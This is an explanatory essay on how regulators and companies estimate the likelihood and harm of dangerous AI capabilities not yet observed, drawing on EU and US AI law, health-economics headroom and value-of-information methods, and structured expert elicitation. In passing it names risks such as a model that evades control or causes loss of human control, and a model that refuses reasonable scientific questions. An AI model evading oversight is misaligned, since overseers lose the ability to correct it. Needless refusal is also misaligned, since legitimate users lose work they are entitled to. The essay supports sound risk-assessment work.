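# Judging the risks of AI capabilities that no one has yet observed

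## Why decision-makers want numbers for capabilities that do not yet exist

Governments and AI companies now have to estimate how likely an AI system is to gain some harmful ability, how soon, and how much damage would follow. They need these estimates before any system has shown the ability, because safeguards take time to build. Most of the methods they can draw on come from health economists who value treatments still in development, engineers who work on reactors and aircraft, and people who study forecasting and expert judgment.

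The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots and AI agents), has to deal with such cases. Suppose a company tells the Office that none of its models can help a small team design a new kind of biological weapon, but that it estimates a 5% chance that it will build one that can within 18 months. Good protection would mean vetting users, filtering answers and guarding the model's files against theft. An official has to decide whether the company should start now. If the official waits and the ability arrives early, many people may already have access to the model. Requiring protection now would waste the company's money if the ability never comes, and biologists would have put up with a model that refuses reasonable questions.

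Decision-makers want numbers partly because a word like "unlikely" can cover chances that call for different decisions. Suppose safeguards cost €50 million and would prevent a harm of €10 billion. They are worth building if the chance of that harm is above 0.5% (€50 million divided by €10 billion). An official should insist on them at 5% and spend the money elsewhere at 0.1%, yet most people would call both chances "unlikely". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to check. Almost any outcome could be said to fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" raise the damage from cyberattacks. If the prediction is a tenfold rise and yearly losses stay flat, someone can go back and find the mistake.

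### What "unobserved" can mean

A capability may be unobserved because no AI system has it. Testing today's models will not settle whether or when the capability will arrive, so anyone who wants an answer has to forecast.

A capability that no one has observed may also exist already, in a finished model that nobody has tested for it, or tested well. The uncertainty is then about the present, and a better test would reduce it. Testers call the usual failure "under-elicitation", meaning that they did not get the model to do everything it could. Testing is also uneven. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered the publicly released versions of models. Developers have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users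 access on special terms. If a model released last spring already has an ability, a forecaster who puts 10% on it arriving next year has answered the wrong question.

In other cases, tests clearly show the ability, but nobody knows its effect in the world. Hacking is the clearest current example. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, stated in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) that the most advanced models have shown they can find software flaws and write new attacks on them at a level that rivals leading human experts. The Board concluded that system-wide incidents had become both more likely and more severe. A demonstration of skill cannot show how large either increase is, because that also depends on who attacks, how quickly banks repair their software and how far one failure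 spreads.

### A capability is not yet a risk

A capability is what a system can do. Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability that harm occurs, combined with how severe it is. That is the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on which many product-safety standards are based. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents it alongside an older definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The paper describes capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". Under either definition, a model's score on a test of biology or hacking is an input to a risk estimate.

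This distinction changes the official's calculation. The company's 5% was the chance that the ability would appear. Suppose that if it does, there is a 2% chance that some group obtains the model, wants to use it this way, gets the materials and succeeds. The chance of harm is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The expected loss falls to €10 million, and the safeguards cost five times what they save. If the chance of successful misuse were 20%, the same model would carry an expected loss of €100 million, and the safeguards would cost half what they save.

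Risk also depends heavily on uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system than without it. A model that repeats information found in any library may score well but add little danger. California's AI safety law applies a version of this idea by excluding risk from information that people can get in much the same form from other public sources. Murray and colleagues warn that a capability that looks harmless alone may become worrying in combination with another, so developers who check capabilities one at a time can also understate the risk.

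### Probability when there is nothing to count

Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past cases to count for an ability that no AI system has yet had. The 5% in the example is a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly someone expects an event, from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). For example, someone whose degree of belief is 5% should regard €5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Two sensible people can look at the same evidence and arrive at different degrees of belief.

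A forecast is more than mere opinion because the forecaster builds up a record. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help to anybody, for example by knowing that a fifth of the questions in a set will turn out "yes" and answering 20% to every one.

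The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 80% to the claim that a company's next model will pass a certain hacking test. If the model passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25. Bluffing does not pay, either: a forecaster who really believes 80% can expect an average of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both outcomes and gives figures twice as large, so scores from different studies need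 a check before anyone compares them.)

Checking forecasts against results works well for daily rain, where a forecaster gets hundreds of results a year, but it is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a worried expert gives each of a hundred unrelated dangers a 1% chance, a calmer colleague gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome was 37% by the worried expert's estimates and 90% by the colleague's. The hundred results therefore favour the calmer view by only about two and a half to one, although the two experts' estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

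AI forecasters rarely have even that much to go on, because there are no past cases of the event to count and very few results against which to check expert judgment. Murray and colleagues report a shortage of data on harm that can be traced to AI systems. They allow a partial exception for biological attacks, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common they can be. They also found few people who know both AI and the field where it might cause harm. A virologist may have a good record of predicting outbreaks, but we can only guess how far that record carries over to language models.

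No one can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, either. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit an enormous number of internal values to data, rather than assembling a model from parts whose function they know, and have no full description of the resulting logic.

### Who asks for the estimates

The demand is now partly legal, and Europe has gone furthest. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among these chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. Details are in the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to follow to meet their duties under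 the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the Commission's help desk for the Act.

Under the Code, a company sorts each major risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and at least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, giving either a range of dates or a probability distribution, and states its assumptions. The Code therefore requires a forecast of an unobserved capability. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the evaluation group METR wrote for an imaginary developer, includes a section for these timelines.

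Signatories must also model each systemic risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that the Code does not define the phrase and that the field has reached no consensus on it. The estimate need not be a number. A company may rate a risk "moderate", call it unlikely but high in impact, or give its probability as a range of percentages and its severity as a range of euros. In practice, according to GovAI, companies assessing biological risk use different methods, baselines and formats, and officials struggle to compare the results.

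The AI Office's enforcement powers over these companies began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists among them the power to examine models, to require measures that reduce risk, and to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

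California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable. A one-in-ten chance is surely material, but the text doesn't settle whether a one-in-ten-thousand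 chance is.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same duties to publish a safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and, under the amendment that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, within 72 hours in New York. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year. The incident reports could eventually supply some of the results that forecasters lack, though only for harms that have begun to happen.

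Before legislators acted, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had begun publishing frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and attach safeguards to each. The companies test whether new models have reached the threshold for each capability. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure ability rather than risk. Companies have a practical reason to measure ability, though, because they can test a model in-house before release but can't test what criminals will do with it.

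Aviation regulators set their limit on the danger itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in a rule that Murray and colleagues cite, requires that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need 114,155 years of continuous flight to log that many hours. No manufacturer has such a record for a new design, so aviation engineers, too, must estimate the probability of disasters that nobody has observed. They can do so because they can list in advance the ways an aircraft can fail and have measured how often its parts break. Jackson and colleagues think the main obstacle to using this method for general-purpose AI is that such a system works in open-ended settings, where nobody can list all the ways it could fail.

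### The main positions

Specialists disagree about what to use in place of the missing record. Analysts who use early health technology assessment, a set of methods for judging medical products still in development, first work out the most that could be at stake and then ask whether another test is worth its cost. Others question experts using a fixed procedure and combine the answers by a stated rule. Advocates of reference class forecasting distrust the details of any one case and start from how often similar things have happened before. Scenario planners don't say which future is most likely and look for measures that would work in several. Many AI researchers would rather extrapolate to the ability in question from weaker models and tests of related skills. Risk modellers such as Murray and colleagues break the path from capability to harm into steps and estimate each one. Some critics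 hold that no method yet produces a probability reliable enough to base a policy on, and that officials should decide without one.

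## Early health technology assessment: set an upper limit, then price the next test

Developers of medical devices spend money on products whose benefits nobody has measured. At the start, a developer may have no trial results and no prototype. *Introduction of early health technology assessment for innovators, clinicians, and funders* (Wiwatpanit, Teerawattananon and Wang, 2026) reports that a moderately risky device can take up to $30 million to develop, and that between 30% and 90% of health technologies never get into a healthcare system. Economists who practise early health technology assessment (early HTA) begin by asking what the device would be worth if it worked as well as anyone could reasonably hope. If even that would not cover the cost of making it, the developer can stop without forecasting how well it will work. Otherwise, the economists ask what it would be worth to find out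 more before the developer commits the rest of the money.

Grutters, Govers and colleagues (2019), in *Problems and Promises of Health Technologies*, describe the attitude behind this approach as accepting uncertainty and making it "part of our reasoning". They would rather know what a product has to achieve to be good value than have an exact figure for its value. The approach is appealing for judging an AI capability that no one has observed, because its first step, setting an upper limit, seems to need no probability.

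In ordinary health technology assessment (HTA), an agency looks at the trial results and price of a finished product and advises whether a health service should pay for it. Early HTA uses much of the same economics while the design and the investment can still change. Its main users are inventors and investors.

The field got its first agreed definition recently. Grutters, Bouttell and colleagues (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, found nine definitions in the literature and put a new draft to people with an interest in the subject. Many of the 133 respondents could not tell "early" HTA from "development-focused" HTA, which the organisers had also hoped to define, so they dropped the second term. In a second round, 86 of 99 respondents agreed with a much shorter definition, and agreement was still 85% without the 13 who belonged to the group that wrote it. Under this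 definition, early HTA informs decisions about further development, research or investment "by explicitly evaluating the potential value" of a technology, which may be no more than a concept.

Espinoza (2026), in *What is new in the early health technology assessment's new definition?*, argues that "potential value" should include more than the health of today's patients. An antibiotic that works in a new way may do no better than existing drugs against current bacteria, but still be worth having in case resistant ones appear. Most published assessments nevertheless use cost-effectiveness models, which compare health gained with money spent.

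### The most a device could be worth

To put health and money on one scale, economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how much longer a treatment lets patients live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year half as good counts as 0.5. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, long regarded £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. In 2026, after a government decision, the range for its technology appraisals rose to £25,000 to £35,000. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* also gives ministers a power to set the threshold themselves, so the value of a year of life in these calculations is partly a political choice.

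Headroom is the most that a new technology could be worth if it worked as hoped. For a medical device the formula, per patient, is

H = λ × Q − C

where λ is the value of one QALY, Q is the number of QALYs the device adds, and C is the extra cost of care, leaving out the price of the device itself. If the device saves money elsewhere, C is negative and headroom goes up. A health service that paid more than H would do better to spend the money on something else, so H is a ceiling on the price. A developer who cannot make the device for less than H has no business.

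Girling, Lilford and colleagues (2015), in *Headroom Approach to Device Development*, illustrate the formula with stapled haemorrhoidectomy, an operation for haemorrhoids that reached the UK in 1998. Their figures come from an analysis that used only what someone could have known by 1995. The developers expected 90% of patients to go home two days earlier, at a saving of £300 a day:

2 × £300 × 0.9 = £540

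They also expected patients to be in less pain and to heal faster. The analysis estimated a 0.24 improvement in quality of life for two weeks, or 0.24 × 2/52 ≈ 0.0092 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, that adds roughly £185, for a total headroom of about £725. Girling and colleagues report £720 because they round the health gain first. By 2007 the stapler was on sale for £420 and NICE had recommended it.

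The savings from shorter hospital stays alone would have covered that price, so a developer in 1995 could have seriously doubted the effect on pain and still gone ahead. At today's lower threshold of £25,000, the headroom would be about £770, so the political choice of threshold hardly matters here either. Few cases are this easy, and Girling and colleagues say they picked theirs for clarity.

Girling and colleagues recommend using optimistic but plausible figures at this stage. Dropping a good idea at the start loses everything it might have earned, but a developer who continues with a bad idea can still drop it at the next review, before spending much. This deliberate bias should fade, and by launch they want the developer to think like a "hard-nosed purchaser".

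### What it is worth to wait for a trial

Their other example is an imaginary implant for heart failure, which nobody has yet tried in patients. Each one would cost £5,000 to make and would add £3,000 to the cost of the patient's care. Half of the experts expect it to add 0.5 QALYs and the other half expect it to do nothing. The developer has no reason to trust one camp more than the other. At £30,000 per QALY, headroom is

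- £15,000 − £3,000 = £12,000 if the optimists are right
- £0 − £3,000 = −£3,000 if the pessimists are right

The average is £4,500, which is £500 less than the implant costs to make. A developer who had to decide today should give up.

Suppose, though, that a clinical trial would show which camp is right, and that the developer can wait for it. If the pessimists turn out to be right, the developer stops before making any implants for sale, and earns nothing. If the optimists are right, each implant brings in £12,000 − £5,000 = £7,000. With equal chances, the project is worth

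½ × £0 + ½ × £7,000 = £3,500

per implant, before the cost of the trial and the rest of the development work. Girling and colleagues assume 200 sales in the first year. On those sales alone, the developer should carry on if the remaining costs come to less than £700,000. The average opinion of the implant is exactly what it was before. The £3,500 comes from being able to walk away after a bad result.

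This gain is the *value of information*. Write X for the profit on each implant (headroom minus production cost), and E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Someone who decides now can stop and get nothing or go ahead and get the average profit, so the better choice is worth max(0, E[X]). Someone who learns X first can make the right choice in every case, which is worth E[max(0, X)] on average. So

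value of information = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

For the implant this is £3,500 − £0. It can never be negative, because the developer is free to ignore the trial's result. It is zero whenever no possible result would change the decision, however much experts disagree. If the optimists had hoped for only 0.2 QALYs, headroom would have been £3,000 at best, the developer would have stopped in any case, and the trial would have had no value. The trial would also have no value if the dispute were between 0.3 and 0.5 QALYs, since headroom would then be at least £6,000 and the developer would go ahead either way.

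Real trials leave some doubt, and experts rarely split into two camps. Girling and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with opinions spread along a bell curve around 0.25 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Average headroom is still £4,500, but a perfect trial is now worth only £1,260 per implant, and a trial that removes half of the uncertainty (measured as variance) is worth about £830. The most the developer should spend on a perfect trial drops from £700,000 to £252,000, and the limit for the weaker trial is about £166,000. So the value of a test depends on how far apart the experts are as well as on their average. Girling and colleagues accept that the experts need "calibrating", which structured expert elicitation tries to do.

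Grutters and her team were more wary of probabilities at this stage and left them out of their own assessments of uncertainty. They argued that distributions based on so little evidence can produce "pseudo-certainty" and mislead the client. Early HTA is therefore divided over the use of probabilities. The headroom step doesn't need them, but calculating the value of a trial requires a probability for each possible result.

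Some uncertainty will remain until launch, however much the developer spends. A trial can measure how well a device works, but the developer will find out how many hospitals buy it only once it is on sale. Girling and colleagues conclude that waiting has no value in itself if a question would take an impossibly large study to answer, or if the answer depends on what other people do later.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three amounts a person might learn. "Perfect information" means learning every uncertain quantity in a model, and its value is the most that any research could be worth. "Partial perfect information" means learning one quantity exactly. "Sample information" is what a particular study of a particular size would provide, and the study is worth doing if the value of that information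 exceeds the study's cost. To estimate the value for a whole country, the analyst multiplies the value per patient by the number of people the decision affects. The health economist Grimm and co-authors warn that this total may be too high if the analyst ignores how many people will actually take up the treatment.

### Working backwards from the cost

Developers often know roughly what a product will cost long before they know whether it works. *Threshold analysis* starts from the cost and finds the smallest benefit that would justify it. For the heart implant, the health gain has to be worth at least £3,000 + £5,000 = £8,000. At £30,000 per QALY, that is about 0.27 QALYs, or a little over three months in full health. An expert who can't say how many QALYs the implant will add may still be willing to say whether it will add at least 0.27. The 0.5% at which the AI Office's €50 million of safeguards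 begin to justify their cost is also a threshold of this kind.

Wang, Rattanavipapong and Teerawattananon (2021), in *Using health technology assessment to set priority, inform target product profiles*, describe an exercise they ran for inventors in Singapore. The inventors have a treatment for varicose veins that costs $2,150 more per patient than surgery and adds 0.25 QALYs, or about $8,600 per QALY. The payer in the exercise will pay at most $7,000 per QALY, so the treatment must either cost about $400 less per patient or work better. Wang and colleagues also set a stricter target that requires the treatment to be good value in at least 90% of simulations that vary all the inputs at once.

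The analyst can search for two thresholds together. *Early evaluation of a screen-and-treat strategy using high-risk HPV testing for Uganda* covers a cervical cancer programme that would fail if too few women came for screening or too few of those who needed treatment went through with it. The paper tests 100 combinations of the two rates to find the lowest at which headroom is positive. It values a year of life at only a tenth of Uganda's GDP per person because the country has so little to spend on health.

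### How well headroom has predicted success

Chapman, Taylor and Girling (2014), in *Early HTA to Inform Medical Device Development Decisions*, applied the headroom method retrospectively to 20 devices and diagnostic tests from a British database of emerging technologies, then checked which ones the National Health Service had gone on to use. The method's sensitivity was 92%, meaning that it gave favourable results for 92% of the products the service adopted. Its negative predictive value was 67%, meaning that two-thirds of the products with unfavourable results were not adopted.

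These figures are less impressive than they look. With 20 products, they are possible only if headroom counted against three, one of them wrongly. If the other 17 all passed, the health service adopted 11 or 12 of them (65% to 71%), compared with 12 or 13 of the full 20 (60% to 65%). A developer therefore learned very little from passing the test, and a method that approved everything would have had 100% sensitivity. Chapman (2013), in *The use of early economic evaluation to inform medical device decisions*, adds that the products were already close to market. The method may do better or worse on rough ideas, and these 20 cases cannot show which. Chapman and colleagues had more confidence in headroom when they considered it alongside other facts about each product's clinical use and market.

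In a 2019 paper, Grutters and colleagues reviewed 32 assessments that their own group had made of 30 innovations. All 30 had the potential to be good value, and no assessment ended in a firm "no". Device companies had commissioned 91% of the assessments, and presumably few companies pay to study a product they don't believe in. But the team did not attribute the result to this selection alone. They expect that best-case analyses will hardly ever produce a firm "no" in any setting.

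Kim, Goodall and Liew (2020), in *The Potential for Early Health Economic Modelling in Health Technology Assessment*, replied that this was a small sample from a single group, and regretted how little published evidence there is that early modelling works. A later American study, *Applying early health technology assessment (e-HTA) to inform investment in novel health* (Elsisi, Canestaro and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It reviewed ten assessments of products that had not reached clinical trials. None led to an unequivocal "no", although one discouraged further investment without better evidence. Eight of the ten developers interviewed called the work useful, but six said it had not changed their development decisions.

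The assessments did often reveal something clients had missed. One company in the Dutch set had a device to prevent the side effects of an expensive treatment, so that patients could stay on the full dose. The assessors found recent studies in which the full dose helped such patients no more than the lower one. Even if the device had worked perfectly, its main effect might have been to increase spending on the treatment. Grutters and colleagues point out that a developer can often check whether the aim of a product, such as fewer complications, improves health before building it.

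### From the best case to the worst case

For a dangerous capability, the analyst has to replace the optimistic limit on benefit with a pessimistic limit on harm. No safeguard can be worth more than the worst plausible damage it could prevent. If safeguards cost €50 million and could not, on any reasonable assumption, prevent more than €20 million of harm, the official can reject them without asking how likely the capability is. Some AI hazards must be like this. For example, a model that could forge parking permits would cost cities a limited amount of money, and no one needs to forecast when it will arrive.

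For biological weapons, by contrast, the worst plausible attack would cost far more than almost any safeguard, so the upper limit almost always justifies the safeguard. An official who repeated the Dutch exercise with 32 catastrophic AI risks would probably find reason to act on all of them but no way to rank them. Ranking them requires probabilities, and the appeal of starting from a limit was that it didn't require any.

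A pessimistic limit is more useful for small decisions. Girling and colleagues can be optimistic because continuing to the next review costs little and the developer can reverse that decision. By the same reasoning, a bad enough worst case can justify one more test or a short delay before release, but it is a much weaker argument for a burdensome restriction that will be hard to lift. The case for pessimism is stronger when a company plans to publish a model's files for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them.

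No authority has also said how much an official should pay to prevent a death from an AI-assisted attack, whereas a British device maker can look up what a quality-adjusted life year is worth. California's SB 53 sets a number of casualties and a sum of property damage, but only to define a catastrophe.

Device makers and AI companies also have different incentives. Some of the 12 potential users Chapman interviewed about headroom raised the problem of objectivity, because the people who believe in a device may also supply the figures. A device maker that inflates the headroom will waste some of its own money, whereas an AI company assessing its own model under the EU's Code of Practice can save money by understating the worst case, and much of the loss would fall on other people.

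The value of waiting transfers least well. The £3,500 per implant depends on the developer's control of the product, because only the trial's patients get the implant while the trial runs, and nobody else ever will if the result is bad. An AI company has roughly that control over a model it has not released, but a regulator does not, because another company may build the capability in the meantime, or users may discover it in a model that is already on sale. If the 5% chance that one company gave of building a dangerous model within 18 months is spread evenly, there is about a 1.7% chance that the model arrives during a six-month study, and that is from that company alone. The official has to subtract the expected harm over those six months from the study's value, which the implant's developer did not have to do.

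A study of the model can also show only what the model does, not how many people will try to misuse it. That number depends on people's later choices, much as sales of a device depend on hospitals' choices. The formula can still be used to estimate the value of a controlled trial of AI assistance, if someone first states what they would do after each result.

The Dutch advice to check the aim before building the product may be the most useful part of early HTA for AI. Before a model exists, an evaluator could give novices a patient human expert to consult, set them a harmless task that needs the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one, and see how far they get. If most still failed, that would suggest a low ceiling on the uplift from advice alone, a result that an imagined worst case could not produce. The ceiling would not cover a model that gives better advice than the expert, or one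 that operates the equipment itself.

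## Asking experts under a fixed procedure

In the heart-implant example, the value of a trial depended on what experts expected, because no patient had yet had the implant. Real assessments also depend on experts, often with little record of how they were consulted. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a good-practice report for the health economics society ISPOR, cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE. Experts had supplied 173 numbers across 23 of the submissions, but only four of the appraisals included details of the consultation, such as the questionnaire.

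In *structured expert elicitation*, an analyst fixes the procedure in advance and documents each step. The main argument for it is that an official who refuses to estimate how likely a dangerous capability is must still decide whether to demand safeguards, and will rely on somebody's guess to do so. If that guess is a probability with written reasons, a colleague can at least inspect the reasons.

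### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues chose a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for their AI risk models. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a varied panel of about 10 to 20 people and questions that everyone will read the same way. The AI Office might ask, "Of 100 biology students who have this model's help for a week, how many would complete this harmless laboratory procedure?"

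In the first step, *investigate*, the experts look into the question separately and answer in private, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Each answer has four parts, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two

People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the result could surprise them. The fourth part is there to reduce overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst then converted all the ranges to a common one. With L, U and B for the lowest, highest and best estimates, C for the expert's confidence and S for the common level, the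 new limits are

B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a lowest estimate of 8, a highest of 50 and a best estimate of 20, with 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling to 80%, the level used for every expert, widens the range to 4 to 60. If the expert thinks the new range looks wrong, they can change it in the second round.

For a one-off event, such as any company releasing a certain kind of model by 2028, the analyst leaves out the fourth part because the answer is already a probability, and people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own probabilities.

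Next the panel members *discuss* the anonymous results. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure very high or very low, and clears up any wording that people have read differently, but does not push them to agree. The experts then *estimate* again in private, and the analyst *aggregates* the second answers, usually by averaging the lows, the highs and the best guesses.

AI researchers have changed the first step in a way that may weaken it. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back most background material until after the first round, because people anchor on the figures in it. Murray and colleagues give experts the full risk model and other background at the start. This is understandable because so few people know both AI and the field at risk, but it makes the first answers less independent. Fatigue is another problem. Hemming and colleagues suggest at most 15 to 20 questions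 per day of face-to-face work, whereas *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks that needs 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

### Does the procedure improve the answers?

The best test of the whole procedure used questions about the Great Barrier Reef. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the reef's near future, such as water temperature and the catch of coral trout. They later compared the answers with the actual measurements. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both.

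One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find, on average, per two-minute tow across a particular reef. In one group, all but one person answered 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the mean to 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. One participant explained that an answer of 60 had been a mistake and changed it to 0.6. An improvement that large probably came more from catching mistakes than from new insight, but an uncaught mistake in a risk estimate could have serious consequences.

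Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) report less encouraging results in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*. They ran experiments with simulated medical data, so they knew exactly what evidence each participant had seen, and then showed participants summaries of a group's answers. Those who revised their estimates were no more or less accurate than those who did not. These participants had only numbers to react to, while the reef groups could exchange reasons and corrections, which may explain the different results.

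*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups have also done well at predicting which scientific findings other researchers could replicate. In both that work and the reef study, someone could check the answers within a reasonable time and the experts had seen many similar cases, but neither is true of a capability that no AI system has shown.

### Delphi and the Sheffield framework

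Delphi, the older method that IDEA builds on, normally keeps the experts apart. Over several rounds, they answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. No one has to contradict a famous colleague in person, and a panel can have hundreds of members. Classic Delphi continues until the answers converge, though researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as "consensus". The European Food Safety Authority's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the results.

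In the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts first give their probabilities individually, then meet and try to agree on one distribution. If they can't, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views. Discussion helps when each expert knows a different part of the problem, but it can also lead the group to agree on too narrow a range or on contradictory answers. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, describe a pilot in which a group agreed on a median healing time longer than the time it gave for 70% of patients to heal, which is impossible.

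Consensus can also hide the reason for doing more research. The heart-implant trial was valuable because the experts disagreed. If they had met and settled on the midpoint, which was too low to cover the cost of production, a developer who took that figure as certain would have cancelled the project without paying for a trial.

The ISPOR report suggests consensus methods for early assessments, where experts may need to draw on each other's knowledge, but warns against them when the purpose is to decide on further research. An official judging an unobserved AI capability is usually both making an early assessment and deciding on further research. A sensible compromise is to record each expert's private answers before the group discusses them, and to keep those answers whatever the group later agrees.

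### Three experts, three pooled answers

If the experts don't agree on a figure, the analyst needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that the company in the opening example will build its dangerous model within 18 months at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The analyst could report

- the mean, 10.4%
- the median, 1%
- the geometric mean of the odds, about 1.6%

For the last of these, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

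(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.429)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0163

Odds of 0.0163 correspond to a probability of 0.0163/1.0163, or 1.6%.

With the earlier figures of €50 million for safeguards, €10 billion for the harm and a 20% chance of successful misuse, the safeguards are worth building if the chance of the model appearing is above 2.5%. An official who uses the mean will require them, but one who uses either of the other rules will not. Changing an expert's mind might make less difference than changing the rule. If the most sceptical expert went from 0.1% to zero, the mean would still be 10.3%, and if the most worried went from 30% to 99%, the median would stay the same.

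Each rule can be defended. The mean is correct if one of the three experts has the right probability and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a test gives a result that is twice as likely if the company is on course to build the model as if it is not, so all three experts should double their odds. The geometric rule gives 3.2% whether the analyst pools the answers before or after this change. The mean gives 16.1% if the experts update first and 18.8% if the analyst updates the pooled figure. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric result zero, however high the other answers are. The median would have protected the starfish group's estimate from its outlier, but it would also have ignored an outlier who was right.

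The procedure also needs a rule for combining experts' ranges. If one expert is sure that between 0 and 10 students will succeed, and another is sure that between 90 and 100 will, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, a range that both experts reject. Bojke and colleagues recommend fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions with equal weights, which would keep both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues average the ends, which is simpler, but acknowledge that this method did worse in some large comparisons.

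No rule for pooling experts' answers can show why one expert said 30% and another 0.1%. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the individual answers next to the pooled one. An official whose decision depends on the pooling rule should read the individual answers first.

### Who counts as an expert, and what to do when there are few

The protocols differ in how they choose experts. Hemming and colleagues mainly require that a person can understand the questions, because age, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. Bojke and colleagues put knowledge of the subject first and expect to teach the necessary probability in a training session. Their procedure, known as the York or MRC protocol, calls for at least five experts, who answer individually before any discussion. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses a panel of AI models instead of human experts.

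Bojke and colleagues also want experts on new technologies to have "adaptive" skill, the ability to apply what they know to an unfamiliar case. This skill probably matters most for judging a future AI system, but they found no clear way to measure it. They also found little evidence for most of the choices an analyst has to make. The 16 sets of guidelines they reviewed had only a few recommendations in common, such as using five to ten experts, testing the questions beforehand and asking experts for their reasons.

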